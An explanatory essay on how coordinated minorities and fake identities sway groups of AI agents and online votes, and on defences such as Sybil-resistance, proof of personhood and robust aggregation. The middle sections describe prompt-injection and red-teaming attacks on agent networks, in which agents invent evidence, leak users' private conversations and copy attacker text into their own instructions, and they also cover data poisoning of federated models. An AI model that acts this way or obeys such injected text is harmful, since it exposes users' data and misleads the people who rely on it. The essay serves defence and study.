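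For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The figures for the commercial models were 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

To simulate an attack, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50 and later withdrew them. On the choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the population switched sides and didn't switch back. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, it returned to its original view even after an attack by 225 agents. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of attackers can cause irreversible shifts, but the 35 agents made up 41% of the combined group, well above the human tipping point. They also call a population "misaligned" when it ends up opposing its own initial preference, though such a change is not necessarily harmful.

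### Forecasting an attack from normal behaviour

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tested a way for an operator to find out how vulnerable a population of agents is before anyone attacks it. Twelve agents, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either escalated computer security alerts for human review or dismissed them. The prompt rewarded each agent for agreeing with a randomly chosen partner. After 15 rounds without attackers, the researchers replaced some agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

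Interaction changed agents' decisions even without attackers. Two alerts differed only in whether one unimportant record was missing or late. An agent working alone dismissed them at similar rates, 39% and 34% respectively. In a population of agents, the rates were about 26% and 54%, so the gap widened and reversed.

The forecast starts with logs of honest behaviour, which show how often agents dismiss an alert after seeing a given number of dismissals in their last five encounters. If honest agents dismiss at a rate m and k of the N agents are attackers, the share of dismissals an agent sees is roughly

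[(N − k)m + k] / N.

For example, with four attackers and an honest rate of 65%, about 77% of the choices an agent sees are dismissals. The logs then show how honest agents respond to that much pressure, which gives a new value of m. Repeating the calculation until m stops changing produces the forecast.

| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
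| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecasts are impressively accurate, but the rates vary so little that guessing 65% every time would have produced an average error of only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the forecast. In populations of up to 48 agents, the forecasts stayed within five points of the actual rates but were consistently too high. The method predicts an average and does not predict when a population will be captured. Magistrali and Shani count a population as captured when at least 75% of honest agents dismiss the alert for three rounds in a row.

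Another experiment tested whether agents resist better when they can read one another's reasons. With three attackers arguing for dismissal, the honest agents' dismissal rate rose by 21 points when honest reasons were hidden and fell by two points when they were visible. But in a stricter experiment on the other alert, with six attackers, visible reasons still reduced the rise in dismissals caused by the attack, while also making agents dismiss more alerts when nobody was attacking. The population therefore started closer to capture and reached it an average of 39 rounds sooner than when agents saw random words of the same length.

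A clear rule worked much better. When the prompt prohibited dismissing an alert with a missing record, six silent attackers had almost no effect, and honest agents dismissed such alerts only 1.1% of the time. When the attackers added arguments, the rate rose to 4.9%, still far from capture. The danger seems greatest for borderline judgements, where an agent has little to go on besides its peers' opinions.

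Magistrali and Shani also tried three ways of repairing a captured population: replacing the attackers with new honest agents, making the attackers honest, and removing them without replacing them. Average behaviour returned close to normal each time, even though some attacks had lasted much longer than others. However, all four populations whose attackers were removed without replacement later met the definition of capture again. This may be partly due to chance, because only six agents remained and five dismissals were enough to reach the threshold.

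This recovery seems to contradict the lasting changes that De Marzo and colleagues found, but the model may account for the difference. Llama 3.1 8B sorted the security alerts, and in their gender example, populations of this same model also returned to their original preference from every starting point. The alert-sorting agents probably responded too weakly to their peers to sustain a second stable state, although the statistical uncertainty doesn't rule one out. Removing attackers may therefore be enough for some combinations of model and question but not for others.

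### Coordination without a shared plan

Attackers running a campaign on a social network usually need to coordinate, unlike attackers who always give the same answer. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten campaign agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the other 40 imitated ordinary users. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they regularly reviewed their results and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times.

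| Measure | Knew only the goal | Also knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links between campaign agents that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Original posts on the network that used the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Campaign agents that knew who their teammates were supported one another as much as agents that planned as a group. One agent's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Even agents that knew only the goal mostly re-shared one another's posts, probably because the posts served that goal.

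Planning still seemed to help the campaign reach others. Knowing who their teammates were produced about 60% of the increase in re-shares by ordinary agents, and planning produced the rest. The hashtag figures are less reliable because they varied widely between runs when agents knew only the goal. The audience was also made up of language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people such a campaign would persuade.

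### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made there by 184,909 active agents up to 6 October. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 around the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

In some ways the agents behaved like people on social media. A few posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded at a similar rate. But the agents voted differently. A discussion with ten times as many comments received only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times on Reddit. Only 0.31% of votes were downvotes, so a group promoting a post might meet little opposition.

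It's hard to tell how much of this activity came from independent agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that Wiz could also access about 1.5 million authentication tokens in an exposed database. Anyone with a token could post as the agent it belonged to. An account might therefore have been an autonomous agent, a hijacked one, a simple script or a person pretending to be an agent. Moltbook has since fixed the database, but that doesn't reveal who wrote the earlier posts.

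Spam also distorts the data. Automated accounts flooded 0.8% of the posts with about ten million comments, roughly half of all comments in the dataset. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded these posts, which makes sense for a study of ordinary behaviour, but their results therefore leave out the most obvious manipulation on Moltbook.

There is some direct evidence of attempted hijacking. Tran cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injections in Moltbook's first 72 hours. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Some of these were meant to make agents upvote posts or follow accounts. One actor was responsible for most of the activity researchers observed. The count shows how easily one attacker can reach many agents, but not how many obeyed.

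### Microsoft's agent network

Microsoft knew more about who was attacking whom, because its own researchers carried out the attacks. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human user. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. They could post in a forum, vote, send private messages and trade. Agents with low reputation scores lost access to some tools.

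In one test, the attacker persuaded an agent to post a false warning about another agent, then nudged a few more to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments. Another agent called the discussion a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted publicly, so nothing in the thread exposed its role.

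Another test was a small Sybil attack. Three accounts with official-sounding names contacted agents about an invented audit and named one another as references. Many agents complied. One summarised its private conversations with five contacts, and another added the attacker's text to its own permanent instructions. These agents tried to verify the request, but they treated the three accounts as independent sources.

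A single message could also spread without further help from the attacker. It contained instructions for an agent to reveal its user's private wallet data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the users' expense.

Some agents resisted. One rejected the fake audit, saying "a chorus is not a credential". Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Because agents readily copy one another, caution can spread among them as well as false claims.

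Microsoft Research doesn't give success rates for most of these attacks, so the tests show what can happen but not how often. Better models may be more resistant. Microsoft Research reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections in a simulated marketplace where smaller models were vulnerable. But it also reports that even GPT-5 struggled in the agent network. Because these were different models, the comparison can't establish that the network made the attacks more effective.

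### Laboratory results without a field counterpart

Microsoft's tests on a live system confirm that false claims can spread between agents and that a few accounts can fake a consensus. Neither these tests nor the Moltbook data establish a tipping point. Researchers can't tell which Moltbook accounts belong to a committed group, and Microsoft doesn't say how many agents the attacker nudged during the smear campaign. The privacy manifesto comes closest to a minority changing a convention, but nobody measured how many agents had to support it before others followed.

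Lasting capture has also been shown only in the laboratory. Microsoft doesn't report whether agents still distrusted the target of the smear after the attack ended. Neither platform provides a clear case of agents organising a campaign merely because they knew their teammates. Moltbook's spam floods were coordinated in effect, but a person could have scripted them.

Magistrali and Shani tested their forecasting method only in simulation. An operator could try it on a real network by recording what each agent sees and how it responds. That would be harder than in the experiment, where every agent ran on the same model and considered the same alert. Agents on a real platform use different models and discuss many subjects, so the operator might need a separate forecast for each kind of decision. The forecast is also based on counts of opinions and leaves out the arguments for them, and it was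 less accurate when attackers argued their case.

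## Making extra identities expensive

In Microsoft's agent network, three fake accounts could vouch for one another because the other agents couldn't check whether one person ran all three. A reliable check would stop Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, but it would have to depend on somebody who already knows which person runs each account.

### Why somebody has to vouch for identities

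*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a network of computers that receive information about one another only through messages. To check whether two accounts have different owners, a computer can ask a trusted authority. Without one, it can only test the accounts itself or rely on accounts it has already accepted to vouch for them.

A useful test is one that a single owner can't pass twice, such as a computational puzzle too hard to solve twice in the time allowed. But the weakest honest participant must be able to pass it too, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If a cheap phone can solve the puzzle in time, someone with 1,000 times its computing power can present 1,000 accounts. All the tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass one test after another, without limit.

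Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose the system accepts any newcomer that q existing accounts vouch for. An attacker who already has q accounts can approve as many more as they like. An attacker with the resources for only one account at a time can still gain many by asking a separate group of q honest accounts to vouch for each new name. With 10,000 honest accounts and a q of 50, this produces 200 identities.

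Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the accounts at the same time, and each account needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. No large network meets these conditions. The model's assumption that honest messages always arrive also favors the defender.

A social network has a central operator, but the operator doesn't know who its users are either. It has to rely on somebody who does, such as a phone company or a government. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for such an authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

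### Rules that make duplicates useless

An operator could avoid checking identities by choosing an aggregation rule under which extra accounts bring no advantage. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the voting rules that treat all options alike and never let anyone gain by casting extra votes or by not voting.

Suppose a vote between two options, A and B, must give nobody a reason to vote under a second name or to stay at home. If a second vote for A ever raised A's chance of winning, a lone supporter of A would have a reason to cast it under another name. If it ever lowered A's chance, a second honest supporter would do better to stay at home. So once A has one vote, more votes for A can't change its chance of winning, and the same is true of B. A vote of a million to one must therefore be decided in the same way as a vote of one to one, and a rule that treats both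 options alike can decide that only by tossing a coin.

Conitzer proved that with more options, all the surviving rules have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins, and if not, a coin toss decides between them. With m options, even one that every voter ranks first wins at most 2/m of the time, or 20% with ten options, because the rule often doesn't draw it.

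The result is much better if extra votes cost something. Suppose winning is worth $100 to each voter and an extra vote costs $1. A rule can then let each vote raise an option's chance of winning by one percentage point, starting from 50% at a tie, because a duplicate vote would gain its owner at most the $1 it cost. A lead of 50 votes makes victory certain, and in a large electorate almost any real majority has such a lead. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, proved that the best rule of this kind almost always elects the majority's choice once the electorate is large enough.

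They also found that the rule performs much worse if it must withstand groups that share the cost of duplicate votes. In the example, 100 allies would together gain $100 from a duplicate vote that costs them $1. To remove the temptation, the rule would have to make each vote count for a hundredth as much.

Reputation scores have a similar problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score is safe from fake accounts. A score is symmetric if relabelling the accounts doesn't change it (Traupman, *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*). In outline, the proof is that an attacker can copy the entire network with fake accounts that endorse one another in the same pattern. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern, so the most trusted fake account scores as high as the most trusted real one.

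The scores that survive measure trust outward from one starting account, along chains of endorsements. They use much less of the available information, because they ignore endorsements among accounts that the starting account can't reach. People with different starting accounts also see different scores. A site that wants a single ranking has to choose one starting account for everybody, which brings back a trusted authority.

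### Phone numbers

Most large platforms require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number. This relies on phone companies, which charge for SIM cards and in some countries check the buyer's identity. Vendors get around the code requirement with "SIM farms", banks of thousands of cards that receive the codes for paying customers.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index that tracks what these vendors charge. The index's prices for the year to July 2025 show how much the protection depends on the country. The last column gives the cost of the 10,100 accounts that the attacker in the opening example needs to make up 1% of a platform with a million honest accounts.

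| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 10,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $808 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,010 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,626 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,724 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,793 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. However, an attacker can usually buy numbers wherever they are cheapest. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can comment on an American election, and few readers will notice. The global average price was about ten cents for both X and Instagram. This is far below the $3 a month assumed in the estimate for Community Notes, probably because customers rent a number only long enough to receive one code.

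WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a foreign number can reveal that an account isn't local. Vendors charge about a dollar to verify an account on either platform, and in the month before national elections prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no such rise. Displaying every account's country might therefore make attacks on other platforms more expensive, although many vendors also sell ways to disguise an account's country.

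These figures understate the price of a usable account. According to its *Methodology*, the index averages the prices vendors advertise, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a vendor charges for failures, a 21% success rate means each verified account costs almost five times the advertised price. Cheap virtual numbers fail more often because platforms have learned to recognise them, whereas a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

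Even so, phone checks alone deter only attackers with little to gain. Stricter SIM rules would raise the price but would also burden people who lack identity documents or can't safely link a phone number to their opinions. The UK took a narrower approach in April 2025 and became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms.

### Age and good behaviour

A platform can require new accounts to wait or earn a good record before they vote. Waiting alone is little burden to an attacker, since fake accounts can age while their owner does something else. It works better if the platform also finds and removes fakes. If it removes a fifth of the remaining fakes each month, only about 26% survive for six months, so the attacker has to start with almost four accounts for each one needed. At ten cents per account, this still raises the price of each surviving account to only about 38 cents.

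Earned standing takes more work to acquire, but an attacker can behave well on matters they don't care about and save the bad votes for the target. For this reason, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues warn in *SybilLimit* that monitoring past behaviour is often not enough. Attackers can also buy a good record, because some vendors resell existing accounts. Requiring earned standing also makes honest newcomers wait, which is a serious drawback for a forum that needs new members or a vote on an urgent question.

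### Links from honest people

Yu and colleagues propose using friendships instead. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and connect them to one another, but persuading honest people to connect with them takes effort. The important quantity is g, the number of attack links, which join honest accounts to fake ones.

In SybilLimit and its predecessor, SybilGuard, each account sends out random routes from friend to friend, and one account accepts another if their routes meet in the right way. Routes from the fake accounts have to cross an attack link to reach honest territory. The protocols make routes that cross the same link merge, so adding more fakes behind that link doesn't help. If the system accepts at most w fakes per attack link and has N honest accounts, the attacker's share is at most

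α = wg / (N + wg).

In a simulated network of a million people, an attacker could get about 2,000 fake accounts accepted per link to an honest user under SybilGuard, and about 10 under SybilLimit. With SybilLimit, an attacker with 1,000 links could get about 10,000 fakes accepted, or 1% of all accounts. Outnumbering the honest users would take about 100,000 links.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a voting system that reduces w to about one. A trusted account collects the votes, and each vote has to reach it through a chain of friendships. Links near the collector can carry many votes, but a link further away can carry only one vote per item, even if there are ten thousand fake accounts behind it. If a link keeps carrying votes that the collector judges to be bad, SumUp reduces its capacity.

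SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes in tests on data from YouTube and Flickr. Its limit of one fake vote per attack link is probabilistic, because a link close to the collector can carry many more until the collector's feedback reduces its capacity. Even one vote per link can be too many. An attacker with 1,000 links could add 1,000 votes to an article on Digg, a news site where readers voted on stories. Most of the popular articles there had fewer than 4,000 votes, and a bloc of about 130 is enough to swing an evenly split vote of 4,000.

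The method depends on links being hard to get, which is doubtful on platforms where people accept requests from strangers. If one stranger in five accepts, an attacker can get 1,000 links by sending 5,000 requests. A platform could count only close relationships, but that would exclude more honest people with few connections. SybilLimit also requires random routes to spread quickly through the whole honest network. Yu and colleagues found that they did in three real networks, including Friendster and LiveJournal, but a small community with few outside ties could still look like a cluster of fakes.

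### Proof of personhood

A stronger check, called proof of personhood, would show that an account belongs to a person who has no other account. It doesn't have to reveal who the person is.

**Identity documents** are the most familiar basis for such a check, but criminals can forge or invent an identity. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities, said to pass banks' checks, sell for as little as $200. At that price, 10,100 accounts would cost about $2 million, compared with $1,010 for British phone numbers. Stealing a million-dollar treasury would then be unprofitable unless the attacker could reuse the identities elsewhere. Document checks also exclude people without papers and discourage those with reason to fear exposure.

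**Biometric checks** compare a person's body with records of people already enrolled. World ID, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's eyes with a device called Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put its reach at about 17.9 million people in April 2026. Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign were among the companies adopting or testing it. Each company chooses how strict a check to require. World ID's users are a tiny fraction of all internet users, so a platform that required it for every vote would exclude almost everyone.

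**Device credentials** such as passkeys are much easier to use. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a phone or computer, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Using one shows that somebody probably performed a physical action, but one person can create passkeys for many accounts.

### Puzzles, AI and Reddit's new checks

CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be solvable only by people, once seemed a cheap alternative to these measures. But they never proved that two accounts had different owners, and attackers could hire people to solve them. Yu and colleagues noted that attackers could also repost the puzzles on another site for its visitors to solve. AI agents can now operate a browser and solve many of these puzzles, which removes most of the remaining cost to attackers. Making the puzzles hard enough to stop current models would also stop many people.

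AI has weakened behavioural checks too. Platforms used to catch fake accounts by their repeated text or inhuman posting speed. A language model can now give each account its own style, and a timer can slow its posting. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Real phones still cost money, but the security firm Human Security warns that AI is making "phone farms", large collections of handsets controlled by one operator, much easier to run (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*).

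In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that permitted bots would carry a label and that accounts showing signs of automation might have to prove that a person was behind them. Most users would never face a check. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit began with passkeys and Face ID and was considering services such as World ID. Reddit regards government ID as a last resort for countries that require it, including the UK and Australia.

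Reddit acknowledges that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. They may stop a fully automated account, but one person could unlock 20 accounts in turn. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users, but it never tests fakes that don't look suspicious. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, which indicates the scale of the problem but not how many it misses. PPC Land (2026) describes users' fears that the system would wrongly flag them, or that opponents would report them as bots to silence them.

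In October 2026 Reddit went further and said it would make logging in the norm for readers. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter were logged out. The change may give Reddit more information about how accounts behave, but it does little to protect votes, because people already needed an account to vote. Fortune (2026) reports that Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, thinks some form of "proof of human" may become inevitable.

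### Real people can still sell their votes

Even a perfect identity check would not have stopped the K-pop fans or the exchanges that voted with their customers' tokens on Steem. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in the essay *On Collusion* (2019) that many systems are safe if participants act separately but fail when they act together, which they can do even if each has only one identity.

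Suppose three people decide by majority vote how to divide $90. They could take $30 each, but any two can agree to take $45 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them $50 to switch sides. Even though everyone has exactly one vote, some majority can always do better by breaking the current agreement.

Votes can also be very cheap to buy. Suppose 10,000 other people are evenly split and a voter will lose $100 if option A wins. One vote decides the result only if the others tie, which happens about 0.8% of the time, so selling it costs the voter about 80 cents on average. A buyer could offer 200 people $1 each and win about 98% of the time. The buyer would spend $200, and the roughly 5,000 people who oppose A would lose about $500,000 in total.

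One way to counter vote buying is to make it impossible for sellers to prove how they voted. Polling booths do this for paper ballots, because voters mark them alone and can't show a buyer what they chose. But online voters can share their screens, and on many blockchains every vote is public, so a buyer can easily check that the seller voted as agreed.

In 2019, Buterin proposed a remedy, minimal anti-collusion infrastructure (MACI). Each voter signs votes with a secret key and sends them encrypted to a coordinator. A voter can also send an encrypted message that replaces the key. Suppose Ana sells her vote and shows the buyer a signed ballot. She may already have replaced the key she signed it with, in which case the coordinator will ignore the ballot. The buyer can't tell, so the ballot is no longer worth paying for. The coordinator publishes the total with a cryptographic proof that it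 follows from the messages, so nobody has to trust the coordinator to count correctly. But the coordinator can read the votes, and a dishonest one could confirm them to a buyer.

MACI also fails if the buyer controls the key from the start. A person who hands over an account and the device it runs on can't secretly change the vote afterwards. In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels had already described how secure hardware could hold a voter's key and release only the votes that a buyer had paid for. They called a vote-buying group built this way a "Dark DAO". In-person votes are harder to sell this way, but most online communities can't hold them.

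Hiding individual votes from buyers would also hide them from outside investigators. Outsiders could find the five accounts that worked together in the British election because X publishes its raters' votes.

Buterin's other suggestions, which don't require secrecy, include making people bear the consequences of bad decisions they support and letting the losing side leave with a copy of the system, as Steem's users did a year later. *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022), by Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen, argues that cooperation is often valuable and proposes giving less weight to agreement among people who already have close ties. This could reduce the influence of a fan club as well as a paid bloc, but the system would need data on who is connected to whom, and groups that conceal their ties would keep their full weight.

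## Limiting how much any group can change

Identity checks can't stop real people from acting together or selling their votes, but an operator can choose an aggregation rule that limits what even a well-organised group can change. Such rules limit honest people too, and some suppress sincere minorities more reliably than they suppress attackers.

### Breakdown points

Suppose 20 people honestly give a restaurant two stars and ten coordinated accounts give it five. The mean rises from 2 to 3, but the median, the middle rating, stays at 2. The median moves only when there are at least as many coordinated accounts as honest people. With 20 of each, the two middle ratings are 2 and 5, so the median is 3.5, and one more coordinated account raises it to 5.

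The breakdown point of a rule for combining inputs is the smallest share of inputs an attacker must corrupt to push the rule to any result. It is one half for the median but practically zero for the mean if inputs can take any value, because one enormous number can outweigh all the others. A five-star scale gives the mean some protection by capping each rating.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest inputs and averages the rest. If the site drops ten ratings from each end, it removes all the coordinated ratings and the result is 2. If it drops only five from each end, five coordinated ratings remain and the result is 2.75. The breakdown point is roughly the share of ratings that the site drops from each end.

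A group much smaller than the breakdown point can still do damage if honest people disagree. Suppose the 20 honest ratings are evenly spread over one, two, three and four stars, with a median of 2.5. The ten coordinated ratings now raise the median to 3.5. As long as honest raters are in the majority, the median can't leave the range of their ratings, but that range may be wide.

### Robust rules for training a model

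In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data. Each sends a server an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters, and the server usually averages the updates. Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for participants that may send anything.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant who can send any value can dictate the average. Suppose nine honest participants each want to raise a parameter by 1, and an attacker who knows this wants to lower it by 5. The attacker sends −59, and the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Giving participants fixed weights doesn't help, because the attacker can adjust for them.

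The server could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose five honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 100 and the other sends 17.5, which is the average of all seven updates. The average of a set of numbers always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks 17.5.

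Blanchard and colleagues' solution, Krum, scores each update only by its distance to the updates closest to it. If there are n participants and the server prepares for f attackers, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest sum. In the example, each update has three such neighbours. The sum is more than 800 for the update at 17.5 and 0.06 for the best honest ones, so Krum picks an honest update. The guarantee holds only if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest updates don't vary too much.

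Krum uses one update and discards the rest. Engineers generally prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by its worst-case squared distance from the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. No rule can score below

f / (n − 2f).

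With 100 participants, this minimum is 0.125 if ten are attackers and 2 if 40 are. For ten attackers, the paper's formulas give values between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. These figures are multiples of the variance among honest participants, so attackers can do more damage when honest participants differ more.

In *FUSE* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a model to classify news articles, with ten honest participants and four attackers (29% of the total) in each round. Under the most damaging of seven attacks, the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 31% with the trimmed mean and from 73% to 64% with Krum. The training method gave extra weight to participants for whom the model performed poorly, which makes honest updates more varied and attackers harder to spot. With the researchers' own rule, accuracy was still 78% under attack, but the rule needs a small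 set of examples that the operator trusts. An attack designed to evade this rule reduced accuracy on an image task from 82% to 66%.

Other recent work supports this. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), every robust rule tested lost accuracy as participants' data became more varied and as the number of attackers rose from six to 12 out of 25. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that attackers can blend in when honest participants' data varies, and proposes a rule for settings where leading rules fail.

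The breakdown point also depends on what the rule counts. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on medical data from groups of four to six hospitals. In one collection of skin images, a single centre held 53.4% of the training data, so a median that weighted each hospital by its number of images always returned that centre's update, even when nobody was attacking.

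When this centre did attack, accuracy under the weighted median fell by 36.5 percentage points. To separate the causes, Malkani retrained the model without the centre. Losing its honest data accounted for 11.4 points and the attack for 25.1. With one vote per hospital, the attack reduced accuracy by 3.8 points and the missing data by another 7.5. A test that doesn't separate the two effects could make a working defence seem ineffective.

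These rules are harder to apply to a chatbot that learns from the web, because they have to compare contributions from separate participants, and a developer often can't tell which web pages have the same author. Bareilles and colleagues cite research suggesting that poisoned data can have the same effect as malicious updates, so the theory is still relevant to such chatbots.

### Earning influence by predicting well

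The median gives a new account as much weight as one with years of useful ratings. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, which they introduced in 2007 and summarise in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, instead makes accounts earn their weight.

Suppose a recommender is estimating whether Ana will like a film. Whenever another account rates the film, the recommender revises its estimate. Once Ana has rated the film, the recommender checks whether each account's rating moved the estimate towards her rating or away from it. It adds the improvement to that account's credit, or subtracts the damage. On the next film, it shrinks the account's influence so that it can't do more damage than its credit covers.

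Each new account starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. If c is 10 and n is 1,000, the starting credit is 0.01. Suppose the recommender estimates a 60% chance that Ana will like the film, and a new account's rating would raise this to 90%. The limiter allows a rise of only one percentage point, to 61%.

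For simplicity, error here is the gap between the estimate and the outcome. If Ana likes the film, the account has reduced the error by 0.01, and its credit doubles to 0.02. If she dislikes it, the credit falls to zero and the account has no influence left. Credit can at most double with each film, so an account needs at least seven good ratings before it can move an estimate from 0% to 100%.

An attacker can build up credit with honest ratings and then misuse it. An account that starts with a credit of 0.01 could have 0.32 after five good ratings, but those ratings have also improved the recommender's estimates by 0.31. If the account then does 0.32 of damage, the net damage is 0.01, the same as its starting credit. A thousand fake accounts can therefore do at most 10 in net damage, equivalent to turning ten perfect predictions into completely wrong ones.

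This guarantee covers the total across all items, so an attacker could still concentrate the damage on one product. It also counts only a rating's immediate effect, although the rating may distort the algorithm's results again when it processes later ratings. The method needs a later answer to check against, such as Ana's eventual rating of the film, and a vote on how to spend a treasury may never have an agreed right answer.

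The protection also limits honest newcomers, because the recommender mostly ignores their first ratings. Someone who rates only three films can never build up a credit above 0.08. Preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, with the same c, would raise the minimum number of good ratings from seven to 17. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. This loss is modest for someone who rates hundreds of films.

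In 2008 they proved that no other design can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. Someone who guesses at random can look like a well-informed rater until they have rated many items, so a recommender that restricts the guesser must restrict the informed rater too. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore be useless, because it would have to discard everything honest people contribute.

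### A fixed limit for each voter

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) limits each voter's effect without needing to learn the correct answer later. It addresses sites with far more items than people can review. If no honest voter has scored a video, one attacker can set its median score to any value.

Their condition, Lipschitz resilience, requires that removing any one voter's ballot never changes an item's score by more than a fixed amount, L. A group of F voters can then move a score by at most F × L. The simplest rule that satisfies the condition is a modified median. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the ratings, it chooses the score z that minimises

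z² / (2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + …

The first term pulls the score towards zero, the neutral value, like a spring. Each voter pulls the score towards their own rating with the same force, however extreme that rating is. One voter can move the score by at most L. The table shows the results when L is 0.1.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Modified median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinated 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
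| Ten honest 2s | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 honest 2s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 honest 2s, ten coordinated 5s | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 honest 2s, 21 coordinated 5s | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 honest 2s, 45 coordinated 5s | 4.1 | 5 | 2.5 |

In this example, the modified median withstands even a majority, because the spring adds to the honest voters' resistance. The drawback, shown in the second row, is that ten people who agree that an item deserves a 2 can raise its score only to 1, so good items with small audiences get scores that are too low.

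Allouah and colleagues build this rule into a full voting system, Mehestan, which also corrects for people who use the rating scale differently. It estimates each person's scale by comparing their scores with those of others who rated the same items, and it limits each voter's effect on these estimates as well. One of the researchers, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, is affiliated with the Tournesol Association, whose platform asks volunteers to judge which online videos should be recommended more widely.

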